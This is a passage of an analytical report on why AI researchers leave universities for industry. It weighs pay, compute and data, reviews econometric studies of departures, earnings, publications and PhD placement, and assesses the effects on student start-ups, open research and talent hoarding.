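| Pay and equity | People with skills that companies want, whatever equipment their research needs | When offers rise or a stock listing approaches |
| Compute | People whose questions require large experiments | When such experiments outgrow university budgets |
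| Data and unreleased models | People who study the newest models or how the public uses them | When companies release less, or release it later |
| Engineers | People who build large systems | When projects become too big for a few students |
| Freedom from grant writing | Professors whose laboratories depend on outside grants | When grants become harder to win |
| Leave or a joint post | Tenured professors who would not resign | When universities permit it |

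In 2025 and 2026, offers rose, training costs grew and grants became harder to win at about the same time, so a rise in departures fits the predictions in several rows of the table. The researchers' fields are more informative. Economists do not usually need thousands of GPUs to study labour markets, so a shortage of training compute is an unlikely reason for Imas, Jones or Korinek to move. Pay, data, early access to models and the chance to influence an important subject are all more plausible. Koyejo and Li work in computer science, where compute could have mattered much more, but pay would explain their moves equally well.

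Moves between companies help separate the two, because a researcher at a leading laboratory already has a large cluster. Fortune describes elite researchers moving rapidly between laboratories, and an analysis by the data company Zeki Data found Google DeepMind losing ground to OpenAI and Anthropic. Google is one of the world's largest owners of AI compute, so a big cluster is evidently not enough to keep researchers when a rival can offer one too, along with more valuable equity or more appealing work. A cluster could still be enough to draw someone out of a university that has none of these.

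Professors who take leave to work at a company give up some independence and time with students, but they keep their tenure and can return if the job disappoints. The model therefore predicts that many tenured professors will try a company job before they resign, as several of the 2026 recruits did.

It also predicts that professors will find it hard to return when their leave ends. A professor whose equity vested evenly over four years would forfeit half of it by returning to Stanford after two. The professor would also lose the company's compute and engineers, and might have fewer students to come back to. Two-year leaves that began in summer 2026 will end in 2028, and the number of professors who return will show how temporary these moves were.

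### What researchers and recruiters said

Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who go to AI companies on leave to stay there. He told The Information, as 张 reports in Chinese, that if he had industry's research resources, he would find it very hard to return to a university and work with graduate students who had little equipment. This is good evidence that compute can keep researchers in companies, but weaker evidence about why they leave universities, because Gonzalez was imagining himself already in industry. He also did not say whether he would move for the equipment at his present salary, which would help separate the effect of compute from that of pay.

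Others have cited research conditions as a reason for moving. According to 爱范儿, Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, said she needed data, compute and a budget for safety research on the most advanced models. Zellers writes in *Why I chose OpenAI over academia* that large-scale basic research in his field was hard to do in universities and getting harder. He had been happy with the support he received during six years at the University of Washington, and had found most big company laboratories a poor fit for his interests. He seems to have been more concerned about what research he could do next than about any shortage he had already experienced.

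Dragan and Zellers both wanted to do work that requires large models, so the explanation is credible. But a researcher who moves for both money and compute has a reason to emphasize compute, because it sounds better to colleagues and students. Even when true, such statements can show only that compute mattered to someone, not that pay didn't.

Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, told Business Insider that she worried about losing faculty and mentioned compute, data and possible stock listings as reasons they might leave. She sees such decisions closely, but she was describing other people's motives. Two of the school's professors, Jones and Andrew Hall, were to be away for the year. Stanford had bought access to Anthropic's Claude for its students and professors, but Soule said this was not enough for AI research and that the expense was rising. Her concern shows that a university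 can feel short of resources even without training its own models. The school's head of communications disputed that the departures were harmful and said that ties with industry complemented its mission, according to The News International.

新智元 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned staff that a growing number of people were joining for the money instead of the mission. Axios (2026) found that the company's job interviews include a question about putting its mission ahead of its future share price, though applicants can presumably tell which answer the company wants. Amodei's concern covers all recruits, not just academics, but it is notable because he has every reason to prefer to believe that people join for the mission. It also fits the model, in which more valuable equity attracts people who care less about the work.

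### Why some refused

A company that offers researchers better equipment can still decide which questions they study. 爱范儿, citing the Financial Times, reported on the team behind AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Over about a year, Google had reassigned most of the original authors, and nearly a quarter of the full-time core authors had left the company. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work, worked for a time on an AI coding team before moving to Anthropic. Pushmeet Kohli, a Google research vice-president, replied that the science group had widened its work without changing direction. A tenured professor would normally have more say over such a change. Soule made a related case for universities, where researchers can pursue a question for many years without pressure for commercial results.

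Employers may also control what researchers say in public. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new technology employers would not let them publish. He did not name the firms, so nobody can check how common this is. Carson chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic, which makes him unlikely to exaggerate the problem. The companies say their research serves the public. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's internal think tank, says it produces better data for the world even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher, expects the newly hired economists to push for more data to be made public. But she thinks the public will lose something if the economists cannot speak freely, because few experts both know the technology well and have people's trust.

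Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, announced in May 2026 that he would never work for a big technology company. He argues that the prospect of a company job can influence researchers who never take one. When he worked at MIT, he thought most people on his floor had some idea of working at Anthropic one day, and he believes such hopes narrow the research people do and the policies they recommend. If he is right, a professor who stays in academia may already have lost some of the independence that, in the model, is a reason to stay. Casper would still accept AI company money that came through a third party, given the uncertainty of federal science funding.

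Chandar and Frazier worry that as expertise concentrates in the leading AI companies, which they call a "Silicon Tower", society will lose the knowledge it needs to govern what those companies build. Friends and colleagues from their own universities, Stanford and Texas, have moved there. Chandar and Frazier also describe models months ahead of those available to the public and tireless AI agents, which help explain why someone might accept an offer. The more knowledge is held only inside a company, the more a researcher can learn by joining it, but the public also has a greater need for informed people outside it.

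In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urges researchers he trained and others who built on his work to leave these companies if they put safety first. He writes that he once played down the risks because he wanted to continue the research he loved. For researchers who accept his view, access to a bigger cluster doesn't justify working at such a company, because it would help them do harm faster. The usual reply is that companies will build these models anyway and need people who know how to make them safe. Which side is right depends largely on whether safety researchers can change what a company does or mainly help it continue as before.

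Universities could also try to make staying more attractive. Sanders and Schneier advise universities not to compete with companies on pay. Instead, they recommend raising student stipends and postdoc salaries, limiting pay growth for star professors, defending academic freedom, and counting public service and open-source software toward promotion. These changes might keep junior researchers who have modest company offers. But for a professor whom several companies want, slower pay growth would widen the gap between university and company pay, and the university would have to offer freedom, students or better equipment to compensate.

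## Who left, when, and what they earned and published afterwards

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how many researchers left universities and what an ordinary researcher gained by leaving. It follows about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. Most earlier studies relied on surveys or on the employers that authors name on their papers. Publication records lose track of people who stop publishing when they join a company.

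### Linking papers to job records

The team took papers from Microsoft Academic Graph, a catalogue of research publications, and job histories from US Census Bureau files of the quarterly earnings that employers report for unemployment insurance. Because a name is rarely enough to identify someone in these files, the team searched for people with each author's name within 50 miles of the institution on the paper. They then found that institution in the Census Bureau's register of employers and looked for a candidate who had held a job there within two years of the paper's publication. For example, if three people called Wei Chen lived near Pittsburgh and only one had worked at Carnegie Mellon in that period, the team treated that person as the author.

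The procedure identified 63% of the authors, counting each person once per paper. This share hardly changed over the two decades, so the trends are unlikely to come from better or worse matching.

The definitions are broad. An AI researcher is anyone who published more in an AI-related field than in any other, and the AI-related fields include data science and mathematical optimisation. Most of these people have never trained a leading model. A PhD student with one paper counts as an academic if the files show wages from the university. "Industry" covers every employer outside colleges and business or computer training schools, so it includes hospitals and banks. Researchers over 45 who left universities often went into health care.

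The earnings include income from exercised stock options and vested shares, but not unexercised options or any later rise in the value of shares. Some PhD stipends are also missing, as is consulting and contract income, which clients report on different tax forms. The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT and the nine-figure offers of 2025.

### Departures from growing universities

Industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. The number of academic AI researchers in the data also grew, roughly tripling from 3,800 in the early 2000s to 12,000 around 2020, but the number in industry grew more than sixfold, from 3,500 to 22,500. Part of the shift came before deep learning, as industry already employed about 53% of AI researchers by the second half of the 2000s.

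Most of the industry researchers have no university job on record after their first paper. The data cover 42,000 people, of whom 28,000 worked in industry at some point in the period and 20,500 in academia. About 6,500 must therefore have worked in both, which leaves about 21,500 who appear only in industry. Some of them were probably PhD students whose stipends are missing from the files. Even so, companies seem to have built their research staff more by hiring people at the start of their careers than by hiring academics away from established posts.

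The transition rate, the share of academics who moved to a job outside universities in a year, rose from about 1.4% at the start of the period to 2.2% around 2010 and 3.4% in 2021. Among 12,000 academics, the 2021 rate means roughly 400 departures a year. The rate rose 55% after 2010, the increase Akcigit and colleagues emphasise, and by a similar proportion in the decade before, when deep learning was not yet a reason to leave. Some of the growth after 2010 was also a recovery from the sharp fall in hiring that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

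Young researchers left far more often. In 2021 the transition rate was 6.6% for academics under 40 and 1.1% for older ones. With an overall rate of 3.4%, these figures imply how many academics were under 40 and how much of the outflow they made up:

share of academics under 40 ≈ (3.4 − 1.1) ÷ (6.6 − 1.1) ≈ 42%

their share of departures ≈ 0.42 × 6.6 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 81%

Many of these departures must have been graduations. A PhD student who publishes, graduates and joins a company raises the transition rate just as a resigning professor does.

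Counts of professors support the same conclusion. The main source is the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association sends to North American computing departments every year. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) uses it to show that departments lost 405 faculty members in 2022, of whom 66 took non-academic jobs. Those 66 were less than 1% of the departments' roughly 8,700 faculty. About 7% of the 915 new faculty came from industry. If that percentage applies to all the new hires, about 64 people came from industry, nearly as many as left for non-academic jobs. In 2025, departures to industry made up 7.5% of faculty losses, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, while retirements and moves to other universities made up 77%.

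Those figures cover all of computing, and AI professors may have left faster than their colleagues. The figures also probably do not count a professor on leave at a company as a loss. A few dozen departures from a small group of AI specialists could do a lot of damage to particular departments without changing the totals much.

Companies' AI researchers also became younger and more international. Their median age fell from 39 to 37, while academics' median age stayed at about 42. The share born in the United States fell from 51% in 2001–2010 to 45% in 2011–2021, mostly because the shares born in China and India rose. Women's share grew from 16% to 29% in universities but only from 19% to 23% in industry.

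Publishing success made researchers more likely to move to industry. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with people whose papers it had rejected. An acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top company within the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Because the two groups were otherwise similar, this is fairly strong evidence that companies used publications to choose recruits. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, similarly found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave.

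After 2017, the share of academics under 40 who moved to incumbents each year rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share who moved to other employers stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues define an incumbent as a firm at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. They link the change to the arrival of the transformer in 2017, because the design worked best with the data and computing power of large companies.

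The age limit may have produced some of the rise. Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 in 2018. If the team updated firms' ages every year, a researcher who joined Google in 2016 would count as moving to a younger firm, and one who joined in 2019 as moving to an incumbent. But moves to younger firms did not fall, so the age limit could explain the whole rise only if other young firms were hiring more. Facebook, founded in 2004, was too young to be an incumbent throughout the data.

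About 70% of the people who left universities were still in industry five years later.

### Pay at the top and on average

Company pay rose much faster than university pay, especially for the highest earners. The table gives AI researchers' annual earnings in 2015 dollars at two points on the pay scale. A researcher at the top 1% mark earns more than 99% of AI researchers in the same sector.

| Position on the pay scale | Industry, 2001 | Industry, 2021 | Universities, 2001 | Universities, 2021 |
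|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% mark | $595,000 | $1.94 million | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Top 10% mark | $236,300 | $517,300 | $183,500 | $185,700 |

In AI, the pay gap at the top 1% mark grew about fivefold, from about $294,000 to more than $1.5 million. At the top 10% mark it grew from $53,000 to $332,000, almost entirely because company pay rose. Among scientists in all fields, the top 1% gap grew far less. Akcigit and colleagues put that growth at 75%, but they calculated this from rounded figures, and their unrounded ones give 66%.

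The $1.5 million is the difference between two pay scales, not what a leading professor would gain by moving. People near the top of the company scale may have skills or responsibilities that the best-paid professors lack.

For ordinary researchers the difference was smaller but still grew. Men in industry earned on average 21% more than men in universities in 2001–2010, and 70% more in 2011–2021. For women the difference rose from 11% to 47%. Part of the increase came from a fall in the average earnings of academic AI researchers, which dropped by 22% after inflation between 2001 and 2021. The team thinks this was mainly because the field took in more PhD students and part-time teachers, so the earnings of a professor who kept the same job probably did not fall as much.

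Some academics earned money from companies without leaving their universities. The share with a second job outside universities rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and the share of academics' earnings from such jobs rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. Neither figure changed much among researchers in all fields. The true figures are probably higher, because the files omit most consulting, a common way for professors to work with companies.

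### What changed after a move

A simple comparison of people before and after they join a company would credit industry with changes that follow any new job. People usually change jobs for better pay, for instance. Akcigit and colleagues therefore compared academics who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018 with academics who moved from one university to another. Economists call this kind of comparison an event study, because it lines up everyone's history around the same event, here the change of job. For earnings, papers or patents, the estimated effect is

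(change for those who moved to industry) − (change for those who moved between universities)

The team measured each change from a baseline two calendar years before the move. They left out the year just before it, when people may already be working less while they look for a new job. They compared people of the same age, in the same field and in the same year, so that a boom in computer vision, for example, would affect both groups. Measuring each person against their own past also cancels out lasting differences between individuals, such as talent.

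The table shows the estimated differences between the two groups, converted into percentages where the original estimates are in logarithms.

| Time since the move | Chance of publishing any paper in a year | Number of papers | Chance of getting any patent in a year | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the move | −13 points | −25% | +3 points | +34% |
| 1 year | −29 points | −49% | +6 points | +45% |
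| 2 years | −29 points | −59% | +7 points | +57% |
| 3 years | −30 points | −65% | +6 points | +63% |

The number of papers fell gradually, probably because work begun at a university kept appearing for a year or two, but by the third year the loss was large. Before the move, 65% of these researchers published in a given year. That share fell by 30 percentage points, a reduction of nearly half (30 ÷ 65 ≈ 46%), although Akcigit and colleagues describe it as one-third.

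The number of patents rose by 530%, but from a low base. Before the move, these researchers averaged 0.06 patents and 2.09 papers a year. If the university movers' output had stayed level, the estimates would mean about 0.38 patents and 0.74 papers a year afterwards, a gain of about a third of a patent and a loss of more than one paper. The patent estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% range from roughly 120% to 1,700%.

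The 63% gain in earnings is much larger than the 23% that scientists in all fields gained from the same move. Before moving, the leavers earned about 37% less than the people who would move between universities, and three years later the two groups earned about the same. These averages are not adjusted for age or field, but they suggest that many of the leavers were PhD students, postdocs or others on low university pay. A student who gets a first proper salary can easily gain 63%. For a well-paid professor, the gain could be much smaller or, in a few cases, many times larger.

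The university movers had also averaged more papers a year, 3.39 against 2.09 for those who left. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the move, which makes the comparison more credible but doesn't rule out other explanations. Some people may have left because they had lost interest in writing papers, and would have published less anywhere. University movers may have published more after getting better jobs, which would make the leavers' decline look steeper.

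The event study also leaves out short stays in industry. Everyone in the industry group had spent at least four years in university jobs and then remained in industry for at least three years after the year of the move. The results therefore apply to lasting moves made in 2018 or earlier.

Miserocchi and colleagues used different data and also found that researchers published less after joining top companies. They estimate that such moves reduce the number of papers published each year by about 1,000 in AI and 2,000 in other areas of computer science.

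### Where new AI PhDs went

Most published claims about a brain drain use figures for new PhDs. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who argue that industry increasingly dominates computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers, the three main ingredients of AI research. By their count, the share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. They also found that companies' hiring of AI faculty had risen eightfold since 2006, but they report an index, not a headcount, so the growth may have started from a very small number.

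Later figures appear to contradict one another. The 2024 edition of the AI Index puts industry's share of new AI PhDs in 2022 at 70.7%, and the 2026 edition puts it at 77%. Both come from the Taulbee Survey, and both count the same 280 people who went to industry. The editions differ in whom they divide by. The higher percentage uses only graduates who took jobs in industry, academia or government. The lower one also includes those who were self-employed or unemployed or who gave their status as "other". The underlying counts, from Stanford HAI, give both versions:

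| Year | To industry | To academia | To government | Industry's share of these three | Industry's share with the others included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 195 | 84 | 2 | 69% | 65% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% | 71% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% | 63% |

Mixing the two counts can create or hide a trend. In 2011 industry and academia each took about 41% of new AI PhDs on the broader count, or nearly 48% on the narrower one. Industry's share rose by about 30 points between 2011 and 2022 on either count, but comparing the broader count's 41% for 2011 with the narrower count's 77% for 2022 would make the rise 36 points. The narrower count gives 69.9% for 2020, which matches the *Science* article's "almost 70%".

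Between 2022 and the 2026 edition, the number of AI PhDs going to industry stayed almost flat, rising from 280 to 288, while their share fell by 12 points on the narrower count. In the edition's summary, Stanford HAI mistakenly writes that the share stayed flat. The number who took academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI says this challenges the idea of a brain drain.

It challenges the idea that industry takes an ever larger share, but the academic jobs may include many temporary ones. According to NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering, 19.6% of people who received computing doctorates in 2024 had definite plans for a postdoc. Someone who takes a two-year postdoc and then joins a company counts as academic in the year of graduation. Another 22% were still looking for work or further study when they graduated, so a survey a few months later could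 give quite different shares.

The fall in industry's share of new computing PhDs may already have ended. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, whose degree figures cover the 2024–25 academic year, follows a fixed group of 63 departments. Among their US computing PhDs with known jobs, the share going to industry fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. These figures cover all of computing, but AI is the most popular speciality among new PhDs, so a rebound in AI seems likely too.

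Missing answers make all such percentages less certain than they look. In 2025 the Computing Research Association knew the type of job for 1,515 of 2,093 new US computing PhDs, and 935 of those 1,515 (61.7%) were in industry. If none of the other 578 had gone to industry, the true share would be 44.7%, and if all of them had, it would be 72.3%. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but a change of a few points from one year to the next could easily come from differences in which graduates the departments had lost touch with.

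Some departments also don't respond to the Taulbee Survey at all. Its response rate has ranged from 61% to 83% since 2004, according to Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada*. The federal Survey of Earned Doctorates, which graduates fill out themselves, has consistently had a response rate above 90%, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). The Taulbee count of AI PhDs can therefore rise because more people graduated or only because more departments responded.

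The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey Shows Record Number of Graduates and Strong Enrollment* (2024) reports that 30.6% of new computing PhDs took academic jobs in North America in 2022–23, up from a record low of 25.8% the year before. These figures exclude academic jobs elsewhere. Miserocchi and colleagues used online job histories to track computer scientists who had published at computing conferences. Three years after their PhDs, the share in academia fell from around 61% in 2005 to 47% in 2020. The 2020 share is well above the 28% of new AI PhDs who took academic jobs that year by the Taulbee counts, but it covers all of computer science, includes only people who published, and measures a later career stage.

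### Graduates and the whole workforce

The 68% in Akcigit and colleagues' data is the share of all working AI researchers who were in industry. Where new PhDs go to work can change quickly, but this share changes slowly because each year's graduates are few compared with everyone already working.

Industry's share of new AI PhDs can fall while its share of all AI researchers rises. Suppose 680 of 1,000 AI researchers work in industry. In one year, 100 new PhDs start work, 65 in companies and 35 in universities, and ten established academics move to companies. If nobody retires or returns to academia, industry's share of researchers rises from 68% to 68.6% (755 of 1,100), even though only 65% of the new PhDs joined it. The fall in industry's share of graduates after 2022 is therefore compatible with a continuing shift of the workforce towards companies, but data that end in 2021 cannot show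 whether that shift continued.

When a graduate never takes a university post, the department loses a possible future colleague, but it doesn't lose courses, grants or current students as it can when a professor leaves.

### Pay, compute and the timing of departures

Top pay in industry began rising steeply in the early 2010s, around the time of AlexNet, and moves to large established firms increased after 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. This timing is equally consistent with people leaving for money or for compute, because each advance made researchers' skills more valuable to companies and large clusters more useful for research.

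Akcigit and colleagues describe the firms that researchers joined as compute-rich, but their data include everyone's earnings and no information about GPUs. Their results can therefore show that departures rose along with pay, but not how many people would have left if university clusters had been better. Neither the rise in pay nor the compute gap can account for the growth in departures between 2001 and 2010, before AlexNet. The internet industry's general demand for computing skills is a more likely cause, and may have continued to matter later.

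Between 2022 and 2024, training costs kept climbing, but the number of new AI PhDs who went to industry rose by only eight. Researchers can move for money or compute only if a company offers them a job, and companies do not expand hiring at the same pace every year.

Better evidence would require cases in which pay and compute changed separately. One option is to compare researchers across the seven fields in the Census data. Work on mathematical optimisation often needs little computing power, while work on language models needs a lot. If researchers in the two fields had similar company offers but the language researchers left more often, and increasingly so after 2017, compute would be a plausible reason. Another option is to test whether universities that acquired a large cluster lost fewer of their young researchers in the following years than similar universities that did not.

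## What the departures did to students, universities and open research

When a professor leaves, students who would have taken their courses or joined their laboratory have to learn the subject from someone else, if anyone at the university still teaches it. Because nobody keeps good records of what students learn, Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, instead examined how many graduates founded AI start-ups and how much money those start-ups raised.

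### Counting the professors who left

Gofman and Jin searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities, using keywords and the names of 7,650 reviewers and committee members from three large AI conferences. After removing people who had never held a tenured or tenure-track post, they had 4,086 profiles. They counted everyone who had taken a company job or founded a company between 2004 and 2018, including those who kept a university post.

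Gofman and Jin identified 211 AI professors who left for industry, of whom 149 joined companies and 62 founded AI start-ups. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. Seventy of the 211 kept a university post. Departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018. The true total is probably higher, because a check of four universities showed that the search had found only about 71% of their AI professors. If the professors it missed left at the same rate, the total would be about 300.

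Few professors left, but many of them were influential. In 2018, 21 universities lost AI professors, and those who left accounted for an average of 19% of all citations to AI professors at their universities, compared with around 5% between 2005 and 2011. Carnegie Mellon lost 16 tenured professors over the whole period, the most of any university.

### Fewer founders among later students

Gofman and Jin linked these departures to 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and then founded AI start-ups. For each university and graduation year, they calculated the average share of AI professors who had left annually in the preceding years. They then estimated an equation that can be written in words as

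log(1 + AI founders) = the university's usual level + changes common to all universities that year + β × share of professors who left + an adjustment for the department's rank

The first term removes lasting differences between universities, such as Stanford's closeness to investors. The second removes the general boom in AI. β then measures whether a university produced fewer founders after losing professors than would otherwise be expected. The equation adds one to the number of founders because many universities had none in a given year, and zero has no logarithm.

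Departures of tenured professors four to six years before students graduated had the clearest effect. When the share of tenured professors who left in that period rose by one standard deviation, the number of graduates who founded start-ups fell by nearly 5%. Their start-ups also raised about 20% less early-stage money, or $1.66 million less than the average of $8.32 million.

One standard deviation was only 1.2 percentage points, much less than the change caused by losing one professor from a typical department. The average university had seven AI professors and produced 0.67 AI founders a year. If one tenured professor left, the average annual share of professors leaving over three years would rise by 4.8 points (1 ÷ 7 ÷ 3). According to the estimated equation, the number of founders would then fall from 0.67 to about 0.38 in each of three graduating classes, a total loss of nearly one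 founder.

The effect varied widely around that average. Departures from universities with top-ten computer science departments had a strong effect, while tenured departures elsewhere had almost none. The estimated effect was about six times as large for professors who worked on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) as for other AI professors. Graduates with master's degrees and PhDs were clearly affected, but the results for undergraduates were too imprecise to tell. Departures by untenured professors had no clear effect, perhaps because these professors supervise fewer students and some leave after failing to get tenure.

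Gofman and Jin conclude that students missed out on specialised knowledge. The pattern fits this well, since a professor in any branch of AI could have taught general skills such as leadership. The pattern also suggests that free software and online courses, available to students everywhere, did not fully replace expert teachers.

### Whether the departures caused the decline

A boom or slump in a city could affect both professors and students. Gofman and Jin point out that 87% of the founders started their companies in a different city from their university, and that departures affected this group more than those who stayed. This makes a local slump in funding an unlikely explanation. It does less to rule out a local hiring boom, which could draw professors into companies and also give good jobs to graduates who might otherwise have founded companies anywhere.

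To check for university-wide problems, Gofman and Jin looked at graduates who founded other kinds of software start-ups, whose numbers should also have fallen if a university was in general decline. They found no statistically significant effect. The table shows the estimated change for a one-standard-deviation rise in tenured departures four to six years before graduation, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors. The founder figures refer to the number of founders plus one.

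| Outcome | AI start-ups | Other software start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of founders | −5% (−7% to −2%) | −4% (−9% to +2%) |
| Early-stage funding | −20% (−31% to −9%) | 0% (−11% to +12%) |

The check is weak for the number of founders. The estimate for other software start-ups is nearly as large as the one for AI, though less precise, so a university-wide problem could explain much of both. The funding results are more convincing, because funding fell for AI start-ups and hardly changed for the others.

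A change that affected only AI at one university could still make the results misleading. For example, a company that opened an AI laboratory near a campus might hire both the professors and the students who would have founded AI start-ups. Gofman and Jin reply that such hiring should affect students quickly, but departures one to three years before graduation had a weaker effect on the number of founders than earlier ones. This timing is also evidence against the idea that departing professors hired their own best students.

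They interpret the longer delay to mean that students suffered most if they arrived after a professor had left. That is plausible for master's students, but a PhD often takes five or six years, so some PhD students must already have been enrolled when the professor left. They also found no fall in the number of new PhD students with prestigious fellowships, which suggests that the best applicants did not avoid universities that had lost professors. However, only about a quarter of the AI founders had PhDs, and few PhD students win such fellowships.

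The size of the effect is also uncertain. In *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), a workshop report, Gofman and Jin reported a 13% decline in the number of founders, based on a sample of 363. With 504 founders, the estimate fell to nearly 5%, though still in the same direction. The main result depends on departures from 2004 to 2014, because the last students in the sample graduated in 2018. The 80 departures of 2017 and 2018, more than a third of the total, came too late to be included. The evidence supports a causal effect on funding better than one on the number of founders, and it does not show how the much larger wave of departures affected students.

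### What happened to the research itself

Researchers who moved to companies published fewer papers and obtained more patents. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) used Microsoft Academic Graph to compare researchers who moved with similar ones who did not. The movers' citation rank rose by about 5 points at first and then fell by about 0.7 points a year, a rate that would erase the gain in about seven years. The team's later article, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, uses OpenAlex data and reports that movers' work tended to become less novel and less influential.

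Secrecy could explain part of this, because if companies withhold their best results, the papers they release will look less important. Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers who joined one of six top technology firms became 10 percentage points less likely to produce any publicly cited work in computer science. But these researchers produced more AI papers that ranked among the most cited 10%. If the firms had routinely held back their most important AI results, that number should have fallen. The data end in 2023, and companies may have become more secretive since then.

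The decline could also come from selection. Companies tend to hire people after a run of successful papers, and such a run often ends wherever the person works. Miserocchi and colleagues found that the output of future recruits rose unusually steeply before they moved. The estimate overstates the loss from moving if these researchers were working harder to attract an offer, and understates it if they would have kept improving at a university. But selection does not easily explain the temporary rise in citations, because citations should fall as soon as a lucky run ends.

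A change in goals fits more of the evidence. Company researchers have reason to concentrate on methods that their employers' products use. This could make their work less novel but still widely cited. Miserocchi and colleagues found that movers' highly cited work increased in AI but decreased in other areas of computer science, as one would expect if their employers wanted AI work. They also cite *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) for the finding that academics are more likely to produce novel AI work, while industry researchers' work has more impact. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews several studies in which AI research, especially by companies and joint teams, increasingly concentrated on a limited number of tasks and methods.

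The findings on impact partly conflict. The 2025 article reports that researchers' impact declined after they moved to industry, while Miserocchi and colleagues found more highly cited AI papers among those who joined the top firms. Both can be true if a few papers did very well and the rest did worse, or if the top firms differ from other employers. The loss of novelty is more worrying for universities and the public, since a company has less reason to pay for exploratory work that may never lead to a product.

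Universities nevertheless remained the main source of published AI research in the United States. In Akcigit and colleagues' data, industry's share of AI researchers rose by 20 percentage points over two decades, but its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. By 2019, a researcher in industry produced about a fifth as many papers as one at a university. Companies are more prominent at academic conferences, where more than 45% of AI papers have at least one industry author, according to Miserocchi and colleagues.

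### Hiring researchers to keep them from rivals

If a company hires a professor to do useful work, the public may still benefit from better products. The loss would be greater if the company hired the professor mainly to keep them away from competitors. The economists Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian model this behaviour in a working paper, *Talent Hoarding and Upstream Innovation*. Truth on the Market's *Gotta Catch ’Em All?* summarises and criticises the paper.

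In their model, a large company hires scarce researchers partly to protect its existing profits. The basic condition is

value of the researcher's work + profits protected from rivals > pay

Suppose a researcher would cost a company $3 million a year and contribute nothing to it, but would otherwise help a rival take $5 million of the company's profits. The company gains $2 million by employing the researcher to do nothing. Society loses whatever the researcher would have discovered elsewhere, including at a university.

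Wu and Qian tested the idea using a US Supreme Court decision that weakened patent protection for some software firms. A firm with weaker patents has more reason to protect itself by keeping skilled people away from competitors. After the decision, the affected firms retained more skilled employees.

Truth on the Market, a competition policy blog, objects that the data show only this increase in retention. The idle researchers, blocked rivals and lost discoveries come from assumptions in the model, and good management could explain the same behaviour. For example, when patents protect less, a firm depends more on what its employees know, which is a good reason to keep them and put them to work. The objection is strong, and to answer it Wu and Qian would need evidence of what the retained employees did. Patent counts would not be enough, because the court decision itself made software patents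 less valuable.

*Startup Acquisitions* (2023) presents another model in which firms hoard talent for strategic reasons. It predicts that hiring and firing will swing more sharply as the economy grows and shrinks. Keeping skilled workers through a downturn only to avoid the cost of replacing them should have the opposite effect, so a downturn in AI could help distinguish the two motives.

Some companies have reportedly paid leading AI scientists to do nothing for a year before they could join a rival. But Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that top researchers still move between leading laboratories, so any efforts to hoard them are not working very well.

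Restricting movement can be harmful whatever the motive. Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, studied US states that changed how strictly they enforced non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining competitors. Stricter enforcement reduced innovation, especially among the most novel patents and firms, probably because less knowledge passed between firms. This finding supports Wu and Qian's concern about lost discoveries, but not their claim about why large companies hire researchers. A company's good intentions don't help the department that loses a professor, although they may benefit the wider public.

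### What universities gained in return

Companies also gave universities valuable tools. Google released TensorFlow and Facebook released PyTorch, free software packages that spare researchers from writing the basic code for neural networks. The transformer design, BERT and many open-weight models also came from companies.

Gofman and Jin's method cannot measure such benefits, because their equation removes changes common to all universities in a given year, and a free software package reaches them all at about the same time. Their results show how much worse off students were in departments that lost professors than elsewhere, but not whether students in general gained or lost from the growth of company research. Gofman and Jin leave the wider economic benefits and long-term effects to future work.

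The professors' own companies offset some of the missing student start-ups. Companies founded by the 62 professors raised an average of $23 million each in less than two years, and other companies bought a fifth of them. Some students who joined established firms may also have founded start-ups later, after Gofman and Jin's data ended. But these gains went mostly to founders, investors and customers, and did not give the universities more people to teach deep learning.

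A professor who keeps a university post can still work with students, at least in principle. A third of the 211 professors kept one, though LinkedIn profiles do not show how much time they still spent with students. Someone who leaves entirely can also return with experience of large systems and an idea of which problems matter in practice.

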